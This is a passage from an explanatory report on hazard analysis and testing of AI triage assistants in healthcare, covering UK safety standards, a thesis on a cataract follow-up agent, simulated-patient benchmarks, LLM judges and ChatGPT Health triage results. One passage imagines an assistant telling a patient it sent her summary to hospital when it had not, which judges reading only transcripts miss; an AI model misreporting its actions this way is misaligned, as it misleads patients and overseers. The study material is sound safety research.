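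Manufacturers of medical devices, including software devices, follow the international standard ISO 14971, last revised in 2019. The standard covers harm to patients, users and others. Manufacturers can keep their risk analysis private but must disclose the remaining risks. Shahidipour adds that the DCB standards don't apply to a standalone software medical device outside any health IT system, even if the NHS uses it. A hospital that buys a triage assistant of this kind may therefore see only a list of remaining risks, unless its contract entitles it to more.

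ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use they didn't intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines the term in much the same way and adds interactions with other systems. The Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including those for emergency patient triage, to assess such misuse, but these duties have yet to take effect. The term is useful for finding unstated requirements because much "misuse" is ordinary behaviour. A son may answer questions for his father, or a patient may mention chest pain during a call about her eyes. A specification that covers only the intended use gives the system no instructions for either case.

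### Why a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside the rules

Whether the rules apply depends on what a product is for and who pays for it. Under NHS Digital's 2022 *Step by step guidance*, organisations first check whether any of the development or deployment is publicly funded for use in England. If so, they check whether the product supports health or social care services rather than wellbeing, and whether it influences the care of individual patients more or less in real time. A chatbot that a private company develops and offers directly to the public doesn't meet the first condition, so the legal duty doesn't apply, although NHS Digital "strongly recommends" the standards for such products.

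Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on the purpose that its manufacturer declares in the labelling, instructions and advertising. The MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and devices, says in its guidance that some digital mental health tools qualify. A company can keep a general-purpose chatbot outside the definition by not claiming that it diagnoses or triages anyone. A disclaimer probably wouldn't be enough if the company also advertised the chatbot for checking symptoms.

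If the woman who hit her head had asked a general-purpose chatbot about her warfarin, the danger would have been the same, but nobody would have had a duty under these standards to record it. The chatbot would fall outside the rules even though its company could easily predict such questions, because the duty to consider foreseeable misuse applies only to products the rules already cover.

But if a hospital buys a triage assistant built on the same language model, DCB0160 requires the hospital to make sure that the manufacturer complies with DCB0129, according to NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160*. The manufacturer is probably the firm that built the assistant, and that firm may know little about how its supplier trained the model.

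### A symptom checker with three symptoms

Aftab built a small prototype to see how a clinical agent fails. It covers abdominal pain, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across a person's vision). New flashes or floaters can mean the retina is tearing or detaching, and delayed treatment can lead to loss of sight. The prototype is a pipeline agent that recognises a symptom and uses fixed rules to start the matching questionnaire. Aftab wrote all the training examples, about 15 to 20 for each intent.

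Three of the conversations in the thesis went wrong as follows:

- A patient types "1" to choose abdominal pain from a numbered menu, and the agent asks about flashing lights. Its confidence in this reading was 0.51.
- A patient is worried about "some eye discomfort". The agent asks about flashing lights, the patient says no, and the agent records that answer. It never asks about the discomfort.
- A patient who has finished the questions on abdominal pain asks to check flashing lights. The agent treats this as a "yes" to a question it hasn't asked and records flashing lights as present.

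The first failure is simple to fix, because software can recognise the number 1 without machine learning. Aftab suggests buttons or explicit numbered choices instead of free text. These would also prevent the third failure if the patient chose each questionnaire from the menu, but they would not help the patient with eye discomfort. She needs a "something else" button that leads to a person or at least to some safe advice.

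Her case also shows that a test can contain the same mistake as the design. In the test file, the expected response to "eye discomfort" is the flashing-lights questionnaire. The test failed only because the agent assigned an unexpected intent before starting that questionnaire. An agent that assigned the expected intent and started the same wrong questionnaire would have passed. The prototype had no rule for symptoms outside its menu, so whoever wrote the test had to pick one of the three menu options. Aftab identified the danger from the conversation, by considering what the patient had wanted.

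The agent classified isolated messages fairly well, although it mistook a few messages about abdominal pain and floaters for ones about flashing lights. It did much worse in whole conversations, where patients used unfamiliar wording and a misread message could trigger the wrong action. Many correct classifications had confidence scores below 0.7 and several wrong ones scored above 0.5, so a threshold high enough to stop the errors would also have rejected many correct classifications.

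Aftab then interviewed one industry expert for about 25 minutes. The expert considered a missed symptom worse than a falsely recorded one, because the clinician may not act in time. The expert also wanted the process and the information it requires to be clear. Aftab takes this as support for restricting what patients can type, but the quoted remarks don't mention such restrictions. The expert heard about hypothetical failures and didn't see the test results, so the interview helps rank the harms but gives no evidence of how likely they are.

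### A better measure of doubt

In a separate experiment, Aftab looked for a better warning sign than the confidence score. An ordinary classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the intents it was trained on. It has no option for "none of these", so it can give a high score to a message that fits none of them.

The experiment used 6,661 short texts about 25 common symptoms. The classifier was a neural network that reached 99.4% accuracy on messages of the kind it was built for. To measure its doubt about a new message, Aftab has it classify the message many times, for example 100, with a random 70% of its units switched off each time. If *p*ᵢ is the average probability that it gives to intent *i*, its uncertainty is the entropy

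*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

The network usually classifies a familiar message the same way whichever units are off. With an unfamiliar message, its answers vary, so the average probabilities are more even and the entropy is higher. With three intents, for example, average probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.16 bits, while 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33 give 1.58 bits. In Aftab's tests, messages from outside the 25 symptoms had markedly higher entropy. An agent could therefore respond to high entropy by asking the patient to rephrase or by handing over to a clinician.

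### Hinata's calls to cataract patients

The main case in the thesis is a cataract follow-up agent that several NHS trusts already use, which Aftab calls by the pseudonym Hinata. It phones patients after surgery, checks that it has the right person and asks about five symptoms: marked redness, severe pain, problems with vision, new floaters and flashing lights. It then decides whether the patient should go back to the hospital for a review. Patients need only an ordinary phone. A clinical supervisor reviews calls that depart from the expected course, for example because the agent had low confidence in its interpretation.

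Aftab began with data-flow diagrams, which show where information enters a system, what each process does with it and where it is stored. One shows Hinata as a whole, exchanging information with the patient and the supervisor's dashboard. A more detailed one shows steps such as transcribing speech, classifying intents and generating responses. Aftab then applied SHARD's guidewords, such as "omission" and "late", to the numbered flows.

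Most of the potentially hazardous failures began in the language-understanding component, but some came from the supervisor's step. A supervisor might enter nothing, enter a decision before the summary is ready, or enter the wrong decision. Aftab recommended a timeout warning, fields that stay locked until the summary is ready, and a confirmation box that shows the recorded symptoms. Aftab's earlier catalogue of failure modes had no separate category for a human reviewer, and this analysis led to one. This is modest evidence that the method can reveal something its user hadn't considered.

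Aftab condensed the results into four failure modes:

- the agent misclassifies what the patient says about a symptom
- the agent records a wrong value for a critical symptom, or none
- the supervisor overrides the agent's recommendation with an invalid or premature decision
- the supervisor delays the patient's referral to hospital

None of the four is a speech recognition error, which is surprising for a system that works by phone. Aftab did apply SHARD to speech transcription, and warns elsewhere in the thesis that a recogniser can turn "no lump" into "a lump". Such an error could also mislead a supervisor who reads the transcript without listening to the recording.

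The list of failure modes labels the supervisor's delay "human error". But the delay's reference number leads to a line of the SHARD table about late input to the conversation, where the causes are network delays and a fault in the interface. If the table is right, reminding supervisors to be quicker won't fix the delay.

### How the risk matrix ranked the hazards

Aftab linked the failure modes to four hazards and rated each in workshops with the developers and clinical stakeholders. They used the NHS risk matrix, which multiplies severity by likelihood, each rated from 1 to 5, to give a risk score from 1 to 25. Aftab calculated the first two scores below, and the same calculation gives the others.

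| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Linked failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-referral | Major (4) | Low (2) | 8 | Misclassification, wrong or missing value, supervisor's invalid decision |
| Over-referral | Minor (2) | Low (2) | 4 | The same three |
| Late referral | Major (4) | Low (2) | 8 | Supervisor's delay |
| Patient misidentification | Major (4) | Low (2) | 8 | Wrong or missing value |

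Severity reflects the worst plausible outcome. For under-referral, that is permanent loss of vision from a missed complication such as a detached retina. For over-referral, it is anxiety and a wasted appointment. The group recognised that needless referrals use up clinical time, but the rating doesn't seem to include harm to another patient who waits longer as a result.

On the NHS scale, a score of 8 is "undesirable", so the hospital needs robust controls and should reduce the risk further where practicable. A score of 4 is "acceptable" with routine monitoring. As with FMEA's risk priority number, multiplying ranks can give odd results. If over-referral were minor but had the highest likelihood, it would score 10 and rank above permanent sight loss with a low likelihood.

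All four hazards have the same likelihood, so severity alone determined the ranking. Aftab explains the "low" rating for under-referral by listing the controls that Hinata already has. The model is tuned to miss few symptoms, the agent confirms key symptoms and reads back a summary, and two reviewers can correct its record. Aftab calls the human review mandatory, but also says that reviewers check a call when the AI is uncertain or as part of routine sampling. If the agent is confidently wrong and the call isn't in the sample, no reviewer sees the error.

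To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose that 1,000 patients mention a warning sign and the model misses it in 100 cases, the most that its requirements allow. The summary prompts 80 of these patients to correct the record. The model was confident about the other 20, and reviewers sample one in ten such calls, so they catch two, leaving 18 patients whose warning sign nobody has noticed. The group may have had good reasons to expect fewer, but the thesis doesn't report how often symptoms were missed in live calls.

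The log also gives each hazard a single rating, with the controls already counted, so it doesn't show how much safety depends on the reviewers. If under-referral had a likelihood of 3 without the reviewers, its score would be 12. A trust that planned to save money by cutting the reviews could see the added risk if the log had a second column for risk without controls.

### From a hazard to the training data

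Aftab derives requirements in layers, starting with broad recommendations and ending with the data used to train the model. For under-referral, one path runs as follows:

1. The system must use a fallback when the model's confidence is below a validated threshold.
2. The model must detect at least 90% of utterances that fall outside its known intents, and at least 90% of those that express a critical intent.
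3. The training data must include at least 20 distinct utterances for each cataract symptom and at least 20 examples of out-of-scope speech.
4. The developers must retrain the model at least quarterly, or when its accuracy in use falls by more than 3%.

This is more useful to developers than an instruction to "understand patients accurately", because they can check each item, but the numbers have weaker support. Aftab says the 90% thresholds came from internal statistical analysis and agreement with stakeholders, and the minimum of 20 examples came from experience with such models. Twenty may be enough for one symptom, since there are a limited number of ways to say that an eye is red. But out-of-scope speech includes everything else a patient might say, from a question about eye drops to a report of chest pain, and 20 examples can't represent much of that.

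Some of the SHARD recommendations are missing from the five design recommendations and the four system requirements. One is the timeout warning for a supervisor who enters nothing. The two system requirements linked to late referral call for a fallback when the model is unsure and for clear, grammatical replies to patients. Neither would stop a supervisor from leaving a referral unsent. Reference numbers link the SHARD table, the recommendations and the requirements, which makes this gap easy to spot. A team could use them to check before release that every failure mode has at least one requirement that addresses it.

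### How much the Hinata case can show

Aftab interviewed three people about the results: the chief technology officer, who had helped design Hinata, and two clinical stakeholders, including a medical director. The interviewees found the hazards realistic and the safety case useful for governance. Aftab, who had also carried out the analysis, identified the themes in the answers, and no second person checked the coding. No patients took part. Aftab acknowledges that these limits make the findings indicative at best.

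The interviewees' agreement is also weak evidence that the list of hazards is complete. The technology officer summed up the main ones as "either sending too many people back or not enough people back", which a team could have written down without SHARD. A structured analysis might add the less obvious causes, but people who recognise the listed causes as realistic can still overlook a missing one. For example, none of the four failure modes covers a patient who never answers the phone, or one who says she feels fine because she doesn't want to trouble the hospital.

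Aftab had access to hazard logs that predated the study, so a better test would have been to count which causes SHARD added to them and which it missed. The thesis doesn't report such a comparison. It's also unclear how much the analysis changed Hinata, because trusts were already using it. For example, Aftab recommends explicit confirmation and human review, but had already counted both as existing controls when rating the likelihood of under-referral.

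Hinata was a fairly easy case for this kind of analysis because it is a pipeline agent that asks a known group of patients about five symptoms and makes one decision. For an assistant that accepts any complaint, clinicians would need to work out what under-referral means for hundreds of conditions. Aftab leaves agents based on large language models to future work, and expects them to have the same broad categories of failure but with different causes.

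### Evidence from triage tools in use

To find out whether ratings such as "low" are right, researchers have to follow real patients, and few have done so for triage tools. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that had followed patients using such tools in general practices and similar services, published between January 2015 and November 2025. After screening 1,428 records and following up citations, they found four studies. All four tools used hand-written rules or decision trees, and no study of a machine-learning or generative system met the criteria.

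| Tool | Patients with a usable comparison | Safe advice | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish web symptom checker | 877 | 97.6% | 17.2% | 29% |
| Canadian waiting-room kiosk | 300 in primary care | 85% | 2% of all 581 patients | 27% of emergency department patients |
| Dutch phone app | 126 | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| American COVID-19 self-triage tool | No single figure | Not reported | 2 of 16 emergency visits | Not reported |

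The Finnish tool has both the best safety figure and the highest rate of under-triage because of how the researchers defined "safe". Advice that was less urgent than the nurse's still counted as safe, unless the nurse judged the case urgent and the tool did not. The tool exactly matched the nurse's urgency level for only 53.7% of patients. The researchers reviewed each of the 21 unsafe assessments and found no patient whose safety had suffered.

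The Canadian researchers counted under-triage only when the tool missed an urgent case and harm was possible, which may explain their low figure of 2%. The kiosk recognised all 10 emergencies, but with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 69%. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled the Finnish, Canadian and Dutch results and got a safe-triage rate of 90.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.9% to 99.5%. They treat this result as exploratory, and the interval is so wide that it is almost useless for health service planning.

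These figures measure how often the tools agreed with clinicians or with what patients did next, and none measures harm directly. In the American study, 53% of patients whom the tool advised to seek emergency care had not done so within 48 hours. Some may have received needless advice and others may have ignored good advice, but the study did not follow them long enough to find out. No study reported a serious adverse event caused by a tool, but none had looked for one systematically.

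None of the studies checked whether accuracy differed by age, sex, ethnicity or any other social characteristic, although three recorded some of these details. A tool could therefore have missed far more emergencies in older patients than in younger ones without anyone noticing. No study recorded patients' language, so the studies can't show whether the tools worked less well for people who describe symptoms in a second language.

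Evidence on more advanced tools comes mostly from outside primary care. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage. Nineteen used real patient data from hospitals or emergency departments, while the three from primary care used written cases or interviews.

Patients in England submitted 8.3 million online consultation requests to general practices in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, although not all online consultation systems use AI. In 2026 NHS England announced a national rollout of AI triage through the NHS App, before anyone had published a prospective evaluation of its safety, as Alamoudi and colleagues point out. Whoever rates likelihood in its hazard log will probably have to rely mainly on judgement, as participants in the Hinata workshops did.

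## Open-ended conversation: from a list of deviations to simulated patients

Patients can say anything to a general triage assistant, so guidewords seem to have much less to work on than they did with Hinata. As an argument, the difficulty runs like this:

1. A guideword method needs a list of steps and an intended value for each step.
2. A free conversation has no such list, and nobody has set an intended value for most of what patients say.
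3. So an analyst must first sort what patients may say into types, and then apply the guidewords to those.

### One message with three things in it

Suppose a woman sends a triage assistant a message that contains a joke, a refill request and signs of a possible stroke: "Running on empty, same as my car, ha ha. Can I get more of my blood pressure tablets? I keep dropping my tea as well, left hand's been useless since breakfast."

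Guidewords don't always need a list of steps. An analyst can treat the whole exchange as one step, in which the patient writes and the assistant replies. Applying "part of" to that step yields a reply that deals with the tablets and ignores the hand, which is the failure to worry about, but it also yields a reply that ignores the joke. To tell which omission matters, the analyst has to know what the reply should have contained, so guidewords still need an intended value.

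This message does have an intended reply, though. Any triage nurse would tell the woman to call an ambulance and leave the tablets for later. But analysts can't write down every intended reply in advance, because patients can combine and word these things in endless ways.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow either. STPA starts from the assistant's decisions, and "does not advise emergency care when the patient has signs of a stroke" covers this message however she words it. But that does little to help analysts work out why an assistant would miss the signs. A language model might take the dropped tea as part of the joke, or answer only her direct question. A list of the types of message patients send would suggest causes like these, and testers need one anyway to decide what their test patients should say.

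### Seventeen kinds of patient input

Lim, He and colleagues (2025), in *MATRIX*, did this sorting for agents that take a medical history. They drew types of patient input from clinical knowledge, earlier deployments and unusual cases. For each type they wrote down how the agent should behave, then applied SHARD to each expected behaviour to find ways it could go wrong. In workshops with AI developers, a clinician and a safety practitioner, they refined the results into 17 input types, 28 expected behaviours and 40 hazardous scenarios.

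In the Hinata study, Aftab applied SHARD to flows of information inside the agent. Lim and colleagues' version needs only behaviour visible in a transcript, so it also works for a generative agent. For the behaviour "explains what the patient should do in an emergency", the list of deviations includes acknowledging the danger but giving no advice, which "omission" suggests, and giving the wrong advice, which "value" suggests.

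| What the patient does | What the agent should do | One way it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a warning symptom that belongs to the pathway | Recognise the emergency and explain the guidance for it | It falsely reassures the patient |
| Reports an emergency outside the pathway | Explain that it can't handle emergencies and that the patient should seek urgent help if concerned | It promises something that the clinical team can't do |
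| Makes small talk | Reply briefly and return to its questions | It accepts an answer that makes no sense |
| Corrects the agent's summary to something more worrying | Accept the correction and repeat the new summary | The new summary still contains the old answer |
| Is unsure about a symptom | Assume nothing | It fills in an answer that the patient never gave |

The entry for small talk looks like a mistake. Its two hazardous scenarios are word for word the same as the two for unclear or cut-off speech. Neither describes the obvious danger, which is an agent that keeps chatting and never returns to the symptoms.

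The woman's message belongs to at least three types, and the list has no rule about which expected behaviour comes first. An agent that enjoys the joke and then politely declines to discuss tablets has behaved as expected twice while delaying the advice that matters. Sorting the parts of her message into separate types also hides a connection between them, because uncontrolled blood pressure makes a stroke more likely.

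In the example that Lim and colleagues print, the simulated patient's prompt contains a single input type. Testing every pair of types would take 136 scenarios, and testing every set of three would take another 680. But a team could pair each of the two kinds of emergency with each of the 15 other types in only 30 scenarios, and those probably matter most.

### Recognising a hazard that someone has already described

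After each simulated conversation, a judge model decides whether any of the hazardous scenarios occurred. To choose the judge, Lim and colleagues had o1, an OpenAI model, write 80 safe transcripts, one for each combination of ten clinical pathways and eight input types. It then rewrote each one twice, adding a hazard each time, to produce 160 hazardous versions. Ten clinicians labelled 24 transcripts each, so only one clinician saw each transcript. Six language models labelled all 240 in five separate runs.

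| Judge | Hazardous transcripts flagged | Safe transcripts flagged | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 95% | 16% | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 16% | 84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 7% | 85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 15% | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 5% | 75 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compares judges by this kind of difference, because a judge that flags everything is useless even though it catches every error.

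Lim and colleagues picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed almost nothing, and they say it outperformed the clinicians. However, their paired test gives *p* = 0.17, so the overall difference could easily be chance. Gemini's F1 score of 0.96 (the clinicians scored 0.94) is also less impressive than it seems, because two-thirds of the transcripts contained a hazard and a judge that flagged every transcript would have scored 0.80.

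A bigger limitation is that the clinicians and models judging the conversations all had the expected behaviours and hazardous scenarios in front of them, and o1 had worked from the same list when it inserted the hazards. The experiment therefore measures how well a judge recognises a hazard that someone has described, not whether the judge would notice a new one. The judge's instructions define an unsafe conversation as one in which a *listed* scenario occurred. The woman who mentioned warfarin after the assistant had told her to rest at home doesn't clearly fit any of these scenarios. The closest is about patients who correct a summary, and she never corrected anything, so a judge that followed its instructions could pass her conversation.

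Later work suggests that deliberately inserted errors are also easier to spot than real ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, the same judge scored 0.939 on constructed errors and 0.827 on physician-curated errors. Omissions were much harder to find, and the best configurations caught between 24.6% and 36.9% of them, about the same as physicians in a comparable study. Many of the 40 hazardous scenarios are omissions, such as a question that the agent never asks. A judge with a list of expected behaviours probably finds these more easily than a judge reading a note, but a test based on planted errors can't measure the difference.

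Some failures don't show up in a conversation's transcript. Ghafouri took correct records of AI agents working in a simulated health-record system and inserted one error into each copy, such as a skipped laboratory check. When six judge models saw only the final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct records and couldn't detect any error that left the answer unchanged. They did far better when they could also see the agent's actions and the system's responses. Similarly, a triage assistant might tell a patient that it has sent her summary to the hospital when it hasn't, and a judge reading only the conversation couldn't tell.

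### How realistic the simulated patients are

A simulated patient has to act out its input type and sound like a plausible caller. Lim and colleagues first checked whether candidate models followed their scripts. Four combinations of model and temperature (a setting that controls how much a model's wording varies) followed them every time. A human factors researcher then ranked 28 transcripts from these combinations and found Llama 3.3 70B, at a low temperature, the most realistic.

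Finally, 13 members of the public compared four pairs of short extracts, with one from a real patient and one from a simulated patient in each pair, without knowing which was which. Most thought the simulated patient was more realistic in three of the four pairs. Some found short, precise answers convincing, while others thought real patients ramble. Lim and colleagues conclude that there is no single standard of realism, so testers should simulate a variety of patients.

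That conclusion is reasonable, but the workshop tested something narrower than the method needs. The extracts came from routine conversations about bone-protection medicine, and none involved an emergency. A simulated patient can also be believable but unrepresentative. In the printed prompt, the patient is moderately anxious, says "um" now and then, and "clearly describes symptoms". Real patients with dangerous symptoms don't always describe them clearly, and some don't know that a detail matters. The woman on warfarin believed that her evening tablet was for her heartbeat. Nothing in that prompt would lead a model to make her mistake, so a tester would have to think of it and write it in.

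### Emergencies in 2,100 simulated conversations

Lim and colleagues then used the judge and simulated patient to test five models as the agent. Each model got the same instructions and went through 14 scenarios in each of ten clinical pathways, three times each, for 420 conversations per model and 2,100 in all. "Accuracy" here means the share of conversations in which the judge found no listed hazard. The last column shows averages over the five models.

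| Scenario | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency within the pathway | 30% | 30% | 20% | 7% | 3% | 18% |
| Emergency outside the pathway | 60% | 40% | 57% | 7% | 3% | 33% |
| Patient corrects the summary to something more worrying | 57% | 80% | 57% | 20% | 7% | 44% |
| Patient corrects the summary to something less worrying | 87% | 77% | 70% | 77% | 33% | 69% |
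| All scenarios | 64% | 69% | 61% | 47% | 20% | 52% |

The models did worst on emergencies. They also handled bad news less well than good news when it came late in the conversation, which is worrying for triage. The comparison is inexact because the two kinds of correction have slightly different lists of hazards.

Some of these failures are probably judging errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 16% of safe transcripts in the earlier test, so at that rate even a flawless agent would score only about 84%. Allowing for this would raise Gemini's overall score from 69% to roughly 82%, but its score for emergencies within the pathway would rise only from 18% to about 21%, so the judge's overall false-positive rate doesn't explain that result.

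A contradiction in the materials might explain more of it. The agent's instructions say it should ask the patient to contact the emergency services for emergencies outside its pathway. But the hazardous scenarios for both kinds of emergency include incorrect or ungrounded advice, "such as asking them to call an ambulance", so an agent could fail by following its instructions. The woman with the useless hand needs an ambulance, and a judge that applied the list literally might mark the right advice as a hazard. Telling a patient with a red eye after cataract surgery to call an ambulance, however, would be a mistake.

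The accuracy figures don't show which of these happened, because they combine under-triage (ignoring an emergency) with over-triage (overreacting to one). Lim and colleagues say they have released their datasets, so someone could sort the failed emergency conversations by type of error. Until then, "18% accuracy" is good evidence that the agents often departed from the expected behaviour in emergencies, but weak evidence about how many patients they would have left in danger. The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The text gives 14 scenarios but the chart shows 13, and the text gives 81% for agents that don't claim to be human, while the scores in the chart average 60%.

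The models are also old. GPT-4o and the two Llama models date from 2024, and the other two from early 2025. Current models may well do much better, but the later studies in this section didn't repeat the emergency scenarios.

Eight of the 12 authors work for Ufonia, a company that develops a clinical voice agent, and most of the rest are at the University of York. Ufonia's experience with real calls presumably improved the list of input types. The company also benefits if regulators accept simulated conversations as evidence of safety, so an independent repeat of the judge experiment would be useful.

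### Patients who interrupt

None of the 17 input types describes a patient who talks over the agent. The nearest is unclear or unfinished speech by the *patient*. A year later, *When Patients Cut In* (Ellis, Hazel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 follow-up calls between cataract patients and a voice agent already in use. In 20 of them, the patient and the agent spoke at the same time during a part of the call that mattered for safety. Three of the researchers had also worked on the original list, so people who knew this kind of call well had left out overlapping speech.

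When a patient interrupts, many voice agents stop speaking and keep only the words they had already said. The language model then has to continue from a half-finished sentence. Ellis and colleagues simulated this in text. They used four small, fast models because a patient on the phone won't wait several seconds for a reply. In one scenario, the agent is answering a question about sensitivity to light, and the patient changes the subject before the agent has said when to seek help. All four models failed to return to the missing advice in all 30 trials. Without the interruption, three never failed and Llama 3.1 8B failed four times.

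Only 3 of the 27 overlaps in the real calls were of this competitive kind. In the most common kind, with 17 cases, the patient responded after the first part of an answer as if the agent had finished. When the simulated patient did this by saying "okay, thanks", failure rates ranged from 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for GPT-5.4 mini. Newer models can therefore still fail on a type of input that nobody tested.

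Small changes in wording also had large effects. When the patient interrupted a question about redness to report blurry vision, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to ask about redness in 67% of trials. It never failed when she began with "Sorry to interrupt", but the same apology raised GPT-5.4 mini's failure rate from 60% to 77%. Input types are useful for deciding what to test, but if three words can change the failure rate this much within one type, a handful of conversations can't show that an agent handles the type safely.

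Patients can be difficult in ways the 17 types don't quite cover. For instance, *SycoEval-EM* (2026) uses simulated patients who press a model acting as an emergency doctor for care the guidelines advise against. Real users and automated searches may well reveal more of these.

### What an assistant can do with a message nobody expected

An analyst could make the list formally complete by adding an eighteenth type, "anything else", for messages that fit none of the others. Aftab recommends the equivalent for a pipeline agent, an out-of-scope intent with a safe fallback reply. But the only behaviour anyone can specify for "anything else" is very general, such as offering a human to talk to, and testers still have to invent the examples. The category also wouldn't help the woman with the useless hand, because her message already fits three named types.

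Asking a clarifying question works well when the assistant detects that a message is unclear. "Do you mean that your hand is weak, or that it hurts?" would be a sensible reply to a vague complaint, but if the user describes a sudden weakness that might be a stroke, the assistant should give the emergency advice first. An assistant that has interpreted the dropped tea as a joke won't ask a clarifying question, because it hasn't detected anything unclear.

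Developers can also narrow the assistant's scope, with menus or a single clinical pathway. This makes the hazard analysis much easier, but it limits only what the assistant offers to do, and patients still bring up whatever is worrying them. A cataract patient may mention chest pain, which is still a possible emergency even though it falls outside the pathway. A narrow assistant therefore needs to know less about treatment than a general one, but it has to recognise almost as many emergencies.

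Another approach is abstention, in which the assistant declines to act on a message that it finds unfamiliar. Aftab's entropy-based detector, described earlier, can trigger this whenever the entropy is above a threshold. On 1,000 new messages about the 25 symptoms it was trained on, the classifier's average entropy was 0.098 bits. On 1,000 messages about other things, it was 2.025 bits, about 20 times as high. (The maximum for 25 symptoms is 4.64 bits.)

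Those averages make the problem look easier than it is in triage. The unfamiliar messages came from outside medicine, such as "am i connected to wifi", which the classifier labelled as feeling cold with an entropy of 1.057 bits. A more dangerous message would describe a medical problem that resembles one of the classifier's 25 symptoms but isn't among them. For example, the classifier might well label a suddenly useless hand as "body feels weak" with low entropy. The gap between individual messages can also be smaller than the gap between the averages. A correctly classified message about vertigo had an entropy of 0.507 bits, about half that of the wifi question. Aftab doesn't report what share of unfamiliar messages a given threshold would catch or how many ordinary ones it would stop, and acknowledges that the method needs testing on larger and more varied data.

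Even a small share of wrongly stopped messages matters because conversations are long. If the detector wrongly stops 5% of ordinary messages, independently of one another, a conversation with 20 ordinary messages from the patient has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one needless interruption. Developers could raise the threshold to avoid annoying people, but then more unfamiliar messages would get through.

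A generative agent has no fixed set of intents for calculating this entropy. Developers could run a separate classifier beside it, which would have the limits just described. They could also generate several replies and have the agent abstain when these disagree, but samples from one model can all share the same misreading, as Richter and Papadakis found with programs. Unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to danger, since "My chest feels tight" is a familiar message that may signal an emergency, and a question about wifi is unfamiliar but harmless.

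Ellis and colleagues suggest a different kind of safeguard, for things that an assistant starts and then drops. They had tried using a prompt to tell the agent to resume what it was saying after an interruption. With the strongest version, three of the four models failed every time the patient changed the subject, and the fourth failed in 90% of trials. They therefore propose keeping a separate record of every question the agent must ask and every piece of advice it must give. An item would stay open until the agent had dealt with it, whatever the patient said in the meantime, and the agent would return to any open items before ending the call.

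A triage assistant could extend the record to things the patient raises. After the woman's message, the record would contain the tablets and the hand, and the assistant couldn't close the conversation until it had dealt with both. Nobody has tested this design yet, and it would fail if the assistant read the dropped tea as part of the joke and so didn't add the hand to the record.

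## Failures that vignettes, staged conversations and real users reveal

The MATRIX study, in which the models did worst on emergencies, used simulated patients. Researchers also test triage assistants with vignettes, which are short written cases with an agreed level of urgency, and with volunteers who act out a case. The table orders these tests by how closely they resemble a real conversation.

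| Kind of test | How the facts reach the assistant | What happens if the assistant asks a question |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | All at once | Nothing |
| Staged disclosure | In a fixed order | The next facts arrive, whatever it asked |
| Simulated patient | In replies to the assistant | A language model answers |
| Human volunteer | In the volunteer's own words | The volunteer answers, and later decides what to do |

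Each step down the table adds something that can go wrong.

### ChatGPT Health and the 51.6% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective data, such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians independently decided how urgent each of the 60 vignettes was. Half of the vignettes had a single right answer, and the other half had two neighbouring levels of urgency that were both acceptable.

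The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. This gave 16 variants of each vignette, or 960 messages. In every message, they told ChatGPT Health to pick one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

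On the vignettes with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergencies (51.6%), each time by advising a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home. That rate was 95.3% when the message gave only symptoms and history, and 34.4% when it added objective data. People at home seldom have laboratory results, so the higher figure is probably closer to what happens in ordinary use. The over-triage was fairly mild. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency department, and that it typically erred by suggesting something like a doctor's appointment.

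The 51.6% under-triage rate comes from only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack 28 times out of 32, and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) 5 times out of 32. After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health triaged all 128 of these cases correctly. Pooling the two sets would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. Neither percentage estimates how many real emergencies the product misses, because the cases did not come from real users' questions.

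ChatGPT Health's explanations are more informative than the rate. In the asthma case, it identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is progressing. That fits the results, but a single asthma case can't show whether the weakness is general or specific to that case.

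Reassurance from friends or family mattered only in vignettes where two levels of care were acceptable. In those, 13.3% of answers changed with reassurance, compared with 3.3% without it, and just over half of the changes were towards less urgent care. But only 0.6% of all answers to these borderline vignettes fell below the lowest safe level, so the effect did little harm here.

### A crisis banner that laboratory results switched off

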